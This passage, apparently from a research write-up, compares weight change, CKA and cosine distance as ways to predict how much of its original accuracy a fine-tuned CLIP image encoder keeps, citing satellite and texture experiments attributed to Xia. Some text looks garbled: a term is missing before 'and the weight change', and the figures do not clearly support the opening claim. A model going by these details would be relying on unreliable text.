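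Weight change did worse than CKA in some comparisons. Among the texture runs with nearly the best accuracy on the new task, the one with the smallest weight change retained 23.0% of its original accuracy, while another retained 86.2%. On satellite images, choosing a run by CKA gave 50.1%, compared with 41.2% for a random choice and 56.9% for the cosine distance.

One likely reason is that the size of a weight change does not show where in the network it occurred. In one comparison on satellite images, Xia updated only the last block of CLIP's image encoder at a high learning rate. This changed the encoder's weights more than updating all of them at a lower rate did, but the model retained 83.8% of its original accuracy instead of 22.3%. CKA averaged over all 12 blocks reflects the location of a change, because changing an early layer affects everything computed after it, while changing only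 the last block leaves the earlier representations unchanged.

Xia's experiment ranks finished and partly finished runs by their distance from one fixed starting point, so it doesn't test whether similarity between consecutive checkpoints can locate a phase boundary. Testing s and the weight change between checkpoints against the same reference labels would extend the comparison to phase detection.
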